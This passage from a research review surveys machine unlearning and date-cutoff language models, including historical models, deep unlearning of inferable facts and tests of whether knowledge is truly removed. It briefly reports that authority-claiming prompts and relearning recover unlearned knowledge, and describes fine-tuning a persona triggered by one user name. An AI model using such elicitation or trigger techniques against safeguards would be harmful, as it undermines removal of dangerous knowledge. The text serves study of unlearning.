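*ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark for answering as of a given date, defends this approach because each question may need a different cutoff and nobody can repeat the unlearning for every question. That is a good argument for forecasters as long as the suppressed knowledge doesn't influence the answer, but the counterfactual questions show that it often does.

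### A model trained on text up to 1913

The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before the date. This is exact retraining of the entire model, so it takes the full compute of a training run. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve such models for forecasters, each with 1.3 billion weights, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When the models predicted share returns from news headlines, those whose training text covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage, which is a direct measure of lookahead bias.

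For historians, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion weights. They made it in four steps:

1. They collected 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% came from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest included parliamentary debates, scientific papers and London court records.
2. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions.
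3. They trained the model on this text about two and a half times over. They also built its vocabulary of tokens from the same text, so that no modern words could enter that way.
4. They taught it to answer questions with examples taken from the old documents. Every word in an example answer had to appear in its source passage or on a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

The last step is teaching the model to converse. Developers usually do this with answers written by modern people or models, which would bring back modern phrasing and assumptions even if the earlier training text had been sorted by date. Luo and colleagues argue that filtering out modern facts isn't enough, because word choice can also introduce modern influences. They applied their rule only to the example answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people then checked them for anything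 too modern.

To test the cutoff, they took 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They first measured how improbable the model found each event's description and year:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

The average was 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the twentieth century.

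They then asked the model to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. The better of its two question-answering versions gave the right year and some correct further detail for 36 of 576 events up to 1913, and for only one of 1,168 later events. The low score on later events is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it seems, because the model recalled only 6% of events from its own period. If it recalled later events that had leaked into its training data at the same rate, one correct answer would suggest that it had learned about roughly 16 of them, though an estimate based on a single answer is very rough.

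### What the cutoff costs

The next table gives test scores, in per cent, for TypewriterLM and three other models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a larger historical model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Qwen3-4B from 2025. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Model | Billions of weights | Science, easy | Science, hard | Common sense | Common sense, in old prose |
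|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

On the ordinary tests, TypewriterLM did no better than GPT-2 XL, which is seven years older and has about a fifth as many weights. Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. For the last column, Luo and colleagues removed modern topics from the common-sense questions and had a language model rewrite 2,048 of them in the style and setting of an earlier period. In one, for example, cookies became biscuits baked at the hearth. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM nearly matched GPT-2 XL, and Talkie came close to Qwen3-4B.

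Levine and colleagues made a similar comparison with a "modern twin" of Talkie, which had the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on web pages. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the twin's lead on tests of knowledge. They attribute part of the remaining gap to badly scanned books. In their experiments, models learned 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Better scanning should therefore make historical models more capable, though they would still be limited to what was written before the cutoff date.

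### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Even these models have some knowledge of events after their cutoffs. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was US president in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. (They attribute this knowledge both to the released model and to an earlier, smaller version.) The released model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet on Luo and colleagues' test, it gave no fully correct answers about 1,025 events after its cutoff. A very low leakage score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no knowledge of later events.

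Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records, which often date a periodical by its first issue. A series on American mineral resources began in 1882, so a volume describing the republic of Czecho-Slovakia, founded in 1918, was treated as a nineteenth-century text. An earlier version of the model probably learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the same way, from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

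These leaks are easy to recognise because they involve events with dates. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 would be harder to detect, since a tester would have to think of questions that reveal them and then judge the answers. If a historian asks whether a housemaid should have a say in her hours and the model's answer is yes, that answer might come from a trade unionist of 1910 or from the preface to a modern edition.

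Conversational training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie to give answers that Claude scored highly, and they acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. After this training, the smaller version answered in the kind of numbered lists common in web articles.

### Books without dates

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. Old books in English tend to have a year of publication, but the open collections of old Chinese texts don't record when each book was written. Liu first assigned every book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This dated the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century, because Liang is also the name of a dynasty. Most of the resulting collection was from before 1644, but it also contained twentieth-century writing.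 When Liu gave the first model a list of the Qing dynasty's reign names up to the one current in 1840, its top prediction was the next name, which dates from 1851.

For the second attempt, a language model sorted most of the books using their titles, categories and opening characters, and Liu deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. This left 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters, which Liu used to train a model of 983 million weights. A search for clues that the cleaning rules hadn't used found at least four books that were probably from after the cutoff date, 14 dates from the 1840s, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. According to Liu, none of the tests on the finished model would have revealed this material.

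Liu also measured the model's surprise, relative to a modern model's, at histories that describe events year by year. It was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but it began to climb before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of the later material stop in 1820, and officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. The model's training data therefore includes some writing from after the cutoff but lacks much of the record of the two decades before it.

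The same problem arises outside China, because people write many of the best accounts of a period after it has ended. A servant who worked in a country house in 1905 might not write a memoir until the 1930s. A 1913 cutoff would remove that memoir, so the model would have less information about the period the historian wanted to study.

These historical models are the closest thing to a retrained reference model for a whole period, but they would be a poor standard for unlearning. If a developer removed everything after 1913 from a modern model and compared the result with TypewriterLM, the two would differ in general ability and in the kinds of text they had learned from, as well as in their knowledge of the twentieth century. Any later knowledge that had leaked into TypewriterLM would also count as correct. A fairer reference model would be trained on the modern model's own data with everything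 after 1913 removed. But Merchant and Levy point out that much of that data is recent, so there may not be enough left to train a model of similar quality.

### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

A modern model also contains much knowledge of the past, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring it out. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the model then adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

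Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. They put the user name Michael in front of 600 requests and paired them with outdated bird names. After training on these alone, the models showed a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their replies when a user called Michael asked general questions. They then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, paired with still-current bird names from the same book. The share for Michael rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, but stayed low for other user names.

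All the bird names came from one book, so the models can't have picked up the persona merely from reading about birds or from Audubon's choice of species. Michael's answers differed in using outdated names. The training examples contained no opinions or descriptions of daily life, so the models must already have linked such names with other features of nineteenth-century writing. This suggests that a language model represents a period partly as a set of linked features, where one can bring out others.

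It is less clear what the connected whole includes, because the published rates for the nineteenth-century persona don't separate old-fashioned phrasing from period facts or values. Another language model judged whether each reply showed the persona, and a model that had only learned to sound like an old book might also have scored highly. The persona also doesn't show that the model had lost any modern knowledge, just as a model that writes like a novice may still have an expert's knowledge.

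The result supports Luo and colleagues' caution about vocabulary. If a few hundred outdated names can move a modern model towards the nineteenth century, modern wording in the example answers might move a historical model towards the present. It also suggests a problem for a developer who wants to remove a period from a model by listing facts about the period. After the model had unlearned a country house's wages and job titles, an old menu or the name of a carriage might still bring back the way the servants spoke.

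## Why bodies of knowledge are harder to remove than single facts

A body of knowledge consists largely of links, such as those between outdated bird names and the rest of the nineteenth century. The cases so far suggest four reasons why it is usually harder to remove than a single fact. First, the facts a developer keeps may imply the ones they removed. Second, the target shares weights with knowledge the developer wants to keep. Third, people disagree about where the target ends. Fourth, nobody has an adequate test of whether it has been removed. There is evidence for all four, but one study also found that a common unlearning method did the most damage to the best-connected facts.

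### Inferring a removed fact from the ones that remain

Suppose a model has unlearned that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the third. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this invented family to define a stricter goal, deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules such as "a husband's child is also his wife's child", and $U$ the facts that a method removes. If $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts, the method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ when

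$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

A developer wants to reach this goal by removing as little as possible. Here the developer needs to remove only the target and either the fact about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband. If the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the developer must remove that fact too.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people and taught four language models their 400 family relationships, 300 facts about their births and jobs, and 48 rules. Deeply unlearning one relationship, so that it can't be inferred from what remains, could mean removing more than ten facts. They tried four methods on 55 relationships, one at a time, and measured the share of necessary facts removed and the share of other facts kept. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. When it removed at least 80% of the necessary facts,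 it kept 77% of the others on average, so the model lost about 160 other facts to forget one relationship. Even then, the relationship might still be inferred, because one remaining chain of facts is enough.

The more routes there are to a fact, the harder it is to close them all. Suppose unlearning closes each route with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then closes all $n$ routes with probability $0.95^n$, which is 0.95 for one route and about 0.36 for twenty. Real routes aren't independent, because many of them run through the same facts, so removing one well-chosen fact can close several at once.

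*Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses this. For each Harry Potter fact to be removed, its method searches the model for chains of other facts that imply it. It gives each fact a score that rises with the model's confidence in it, then finds the set with the lowest total score whose removal breaks every known chain. The table shows results for Gemma4-31B, a model with 31 billion weights, using NPO with a retain penalty on 100 targets. The middle column shows how far unlearning weakened the chains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the share of questions about nearby facts that the model still answered as before.

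| Facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest set that breaks the chains | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Closing every known route destroyed most of the model's knowledge of the surrounding story, while the less damaging set left many routes partly open. On another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The researchers had ranked the targets by number of supporting chains, so the added targets had fewer known routes than the first 50, and better connections can't explain the decline. It may come from the number of targets, or from the search missing more routes to the added ones, as the researchers suggest.

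A model can also learn something that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on five sets of examples that only implied certain information. The models could then state that information without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. A model might similarly learn the order of rank among country-house servants from hundreds of scenes in which one servant waits for another to go first. Deleting every sentence that states the order would leave those scenes in place. The experiments tested learning, not unlearning, and they used data built for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

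A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child could still infer the relationship from other facts about the family, so the inference is a failure only if the relationship has to stay secret. Bodies of knowledge differ in how much can be inferred. A precise fact about a virus, for example, is less likely to follow from other facts than a family relationship is.

### Recognising a person without the name

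*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested whether models that had unlearned a person could still connect facts about that person when the question left out the name. One question describes Elon Musk only through the Hyperloop, a transport system he proposed, and the right answer concerns Neuralink, his brain-implant company. The test included only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so the model's score before unlearning was 100%.

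After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of the questions correctly. It also wrote Musk's name in its reasoning at least 89% of the time. Writing the name seems to help the model find the answer. When Maharjan and Liu told Qwen not to write it, accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell by more than a third.

They call this an "illusion of forgetting", but of the three methods, only NPO fits that description well. It reduced the word overlap between Qwen's direct answers about Musk and the correct ones from 0.31 to 0.11, yet Qwen still answered 65% of the indirect questions. Accuracy on related subjects also fell to 76%, so much of the loss wasn't specific to Musk. Gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced the overlap only to 0.27 and 0.28, so by that measure Qwen hardly appeared to forget. Llama-3-8B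 forgot more about Musk, with scores of 35% to 40%, but its accuracy on related subjects fell to between 37% and 52%.

For less famous people, Qwen never wrote the name after NPO but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu suggest that it had learned direct links between a person's attributes. If so, a filter that looks for the name would miss the leak. But a model that had never learned about these people might also get some multiple-choice answers right from the descriptions, and the study did not include one for comparison.

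### Sharing weights with knowledge worth keeping

Inference explains how a target can come back. Shared weights explain why removing it does damage. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied this in image classifiers, where retraining is cheap. Their entanglement score compares how spread out the forget and retain sets are with how far apart they are:

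$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\big(\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f - \mu\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the model's internal representation of image $i$, and $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the average representations for the retain set, the forget set and all the images. The score is high when the representations in both sets are widely spread and the two sets have nearly the same average.

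Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. Every method they tried ended up further from the retrained model when entanglement was high. Methods that assign wrong labels to the forgotten images did especially badly. The researchers say this is because teaching the model a wrong label for a forgotten image also gives that label to any retained image with almost the same representation.

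But the forget sets contained different images and might have differed in other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. The more masking they used, the more separate biology became from everything else in the model's representations. They kept the weights reserved for biology because they were using masking to vary entanglement, not to delete biology.

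For the same amount of forgetting, both RMU and a version of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its reduction was small in absolute terms. With a third method, the damage was 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may also have changed something besides entanglement. Still, this is the best evidence that shared representations cause collateral damage. It doesn't show that a science shares more representations with other knowledge than a single fact does, because the target was always biology.

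### Common knowledge and rare knowledge

A fact's frequency in the training text also matters. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions such as where a person worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies. But when given the start of a biography, the model completed the common ones about 20 percentage points more accurately than the rare ones. Training the models to say "I don't know" left completions at least 98% accurate for both groups.

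They found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data is public, so anyone can count how often a country and its capital appear close together. The model forgot rarely mentioned capitals faster and more completely than frequently mentioned ones. This helps explain why the Eiffel Tower's location is harder to remove than Susan's telephone number, though both are single facts. It also suggests that the country house will be hard to remove, because its customs appear in thousands of books. Frequency is distinct from connectedness, though, since a slogan can be common but isolated, and the genealogy of an obscure family is rare but closely connected.

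Another of Zhao and colleagues' results seems to contradict this one. They measured how much a model had memorised an example by comparing models trained with and without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

An ordinary photograph of a dog has a memorisation score near zero, because a model can learn to recognise it from photographs of other dogs. An odd or mislabelled photograph can score close to one. For most methods, the highly memorised images were the hardest to unlearn, so rare information would seem harder to remove than common information.

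The two studies define success differently. Zhao and colleagues wanted to match a model retrained without the chosen images. That model still recognises an ordinary dog, so the developer can leave the original model almost unchanged. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to remove the fact itself from the model. Removing the effect of one newspaper article about Paris may be trivial because many other documents contain the same facts. Those documents also make it hard to remove the model's knowledge of Paris. A body of knowledge is therefore hard to remove mainly when the request is about the knowledge rather than particular documents.

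*PULSE* (2025) supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn than pretrained ones. In models that handle both images and text, removing fine-tuned knowledge reduced general ability by at most about 10%, while removing pretrained knowledge reduced it by more than 90%.

### Deciding where a body of knowledge ends

Even a short document usually contains facts that appear elsewhere. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK around this overlap. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview, a career timeline and a list. Sixty appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in one document each, 12 per document. When a method removes the first document, the model should lose that document's wording and the facts about its 12 unique professors, but keep the facts about the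 60 shared ones.

Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on DUSK. Most could remove a document's wording, but they often failed to remove its unique knowledge without damaging knowledge it shared with other documents. These failures occurred even though DUSK's creators know exactly which document contains each fact, so vague boundaries can't be the whole problem. For the country house, a developer would first have to draw the boundary, then face the difficulty that DUSK measures.

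One way to define the target is as a network of relations. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) defines a concept as an entity, such as a person or an event, together with its direct relations. Each relation is written as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Harry Potter", "studied at" and "Hogwarts". The model must not supply "Hogwarts" when a prompt mentions Harry's school, or "Harry Potter" when a prompt asks who defeated Voldemort. To find the triplets, the method prompts the model itself for facts about the target, and it repeats this throughout unlearning to catch what is left.

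This definition gives a developer a clear target without requiring a search of the training data. But it covers only relations one step from the target, so removing Harry Potter leaves the relations between Ron and Hermione, even though they belong to the same fictional world. It also includes facts that belong equally to something else, such as Voldemort's defeat, which is as much a part of his story as of Harry's. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to later work. Style and attitude don't fit the definition either. A relation can record that a footman is employed by Lord Ashby, but not the tone in which the footman answers him.

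### Testing for something that has no complete list

After settling on a boundary, a developer still has to find out whether the model has lost what lies inside it. SUITE needed dozens of questions for each of 25 facts about a single event. Wei and colleagues propose collecting the related facts that the model retains and having a strong language model judge whether the removed fact can be inferred from them, but a tester has to name each removed fact first.

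Checking only that unwanted answers have gone can also hide differences between unlearning methods. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, for instance that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then tried to unlearn them. Both gradient ascent and NPO would seem to work by that check. But gradient ascent, though good at removing the false answers, struggled to bring back the true ones the model had known before, while NPO restored them in most cases. Recovery was also worse when the passages contained unrelated material, which is a bad sign for broad targets, because texts about them contain a lot of it.

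Even matching a retrained model's answers doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one category of photograph from an image classifier in *Erased, but Not Gone* and compared the result with models retrained without that category. A method called SCRUB left the classifier with 0% accuracy on the removed photographs and 98.98% on the others, compared with 0% and 98.74% for a retrained model.

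The internal representations were much less alike. For the removed category, retrained models scored 0.80 against one another, on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same photographs in essentially the same way. SCRUB's model scored 0.52 against the retrained models. The original classifier, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.58, so by this measure SCRUB had moved it further from the retrained models.

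Yong and colleagues also prove that identical outputs don't guarantee identical representations. A simple case shows why. If a developer multiplies every hidden vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and changes the final layer from $W$ to $WA^{-1}$, the output stays the same:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh.$$

But the changed model contains exactly as much knowledge as before, so the different representations in this comparison aren't in themselves evidence of surviving knowledge. Yong and colleagues found that such models can relearn the removed category faster, which is stronger evidence.

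The removed category had a sharp boundary, and the comparison used ten retrained classifiers. A similar test for the country house would need several retrained language models for each plausible definition of the target. Deeb and Roger's relearning test cannot replace this comparison, because the parts of such a target imply one another. *The Erasure Illusion* and PSALM tried other scores but did not compare against a retrained model.

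### When better-connected facts are easier to remove

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether the best-connected facts survive unlearning most often, as they should if connections always protected knowledge. They used Harry Potter and US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, and built a network for each subject by linking names that appear together in the novels or in Wikipedia articles. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 entries and 35,922 links, and the senators' network has 1,550 entries and 53,835 links.

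They then scored how strongly a prompt $x$ draws on the network:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}.$$

The sum runs over the names in the prompt, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often name $n$ occurs in it, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry and a character two links away once each scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$.

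Shah and colleagues gave four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, 1,200 prompts about each subject. Before unlearning, the models were correct more often on prompts with higher scores, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a retain penalty, they were negative for both subjects and all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25.

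Their explanation is that the Harry Potter method teaches the model other answers and leaves most of the links between facts intact, while gradient ascent changes the weights that produce the right answer. A well-connected fact shares those weights with many other facts in the forget set, so training against each of those facts damages it again. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that using gradient ascent to remove one family relationship damaged the model's knowledge of other family relationships more than its knowledge of birthplaces and jobs.

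Shah and colleagues tested whether the connection is causal by rewriting prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question. For example, they might replace a pronoun with a character's name, or "the legislation" with the name of a particular bill. The table shows how often the models answered correctly before and after the rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | After the Harry Potter method | After gradient ascent |
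|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Lower score | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

All four changes went in the direction the correlations predict. But the experiment changed the prompts, not the connections in the models. After the Harry Potter method, extra names may have given the model more hints. After gradient ascent, they may have triggered behaviour it had learned from the forget set, much as the word "Challenger" set off RMU's scrambling. Shah and colleagues think gradient ascent comes closer to genuine erasure. Their results count against this, because rewording brought correct answers up to 62%, and rewording can't recover a fact that is gone from the model's weights.

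Two other results do not fit the reversal well. Before rewriting, the gradient-ascent models answered 37% of high-scoring prompts correctly and 13% of low-scoring ones, although the correlation was negative. Prompts that claimed some authority, for instance by addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores. Yet after gradient ascent they raised the rate of correct answers by 5 to 17 percentage points over direct questions, in all eight combinations of subject and model. The negative correlation did hold within each type of prompt, so the type may have a separate effect. Correlations of −0.14 to −0.25 account for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in answers.

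The study nevertheless shows that more connections don't always make a fact harder to remove. Their effect depends on how the method changes the weights and how a tester asks the question. Findings on model size are also mixed. Wu and colleagues found that most methods handled deep unlearning better in larger models, while Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the biographies they had seemingly unlearned.

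### The cases compared

The table gives one method for each kind of target. Its figures come from different models and tests, so the rows aren't a ranking. The shop record and the 1913 cutoff are the only cases in which the developer prepared for the removal before training.

| Target | Method | What went | What stayed | What was damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's record | SISA, which retrains one of 20 models | All influence of the record on the new model | Anything other records imply, and old copies of the model | Under 2 points of accuracy on simple tasks, but 19 on ImageNet |
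| 25 facts about the Challenger disaster | JensUn++ with broad training data | Correct answers to every form of question | 4 of the 25 facts came back after further training | Less than 1 point of other knowledge |
| The world of Harry Potter | Fine-tuning on generic predictions | Most references to the books in ordinary completions | Trivia answers about as good as before | About 2 points on a school science test |
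| Dangerous biology | RMU | Most correct answers on a multiple-choice test | At least 88% of the accuracy returned in relearning tests | Introductory virology, close to guessing in two of three models |
| Dutch authors' styles | NPO with a retain penalty | Exact copying of passages | Slightly raised style scores, for uncertain reasons | Similarity to passages the model should have kept |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | His style when a prompt names him | Probably much of the ability, which other inputs can bring out | Monet's style, by almost half as much as Van Gogh's |
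| Prejudice against African Americans | Training on human ratings | Negative adjectives when a prompt names the group | Negative judgements based on dialect | Not measured |
| Everything after 1913 | A new model trained on older text | Almost all answers about later events | Some later text with the wrong date | General ability, which was no better than GPT-2 XL's |
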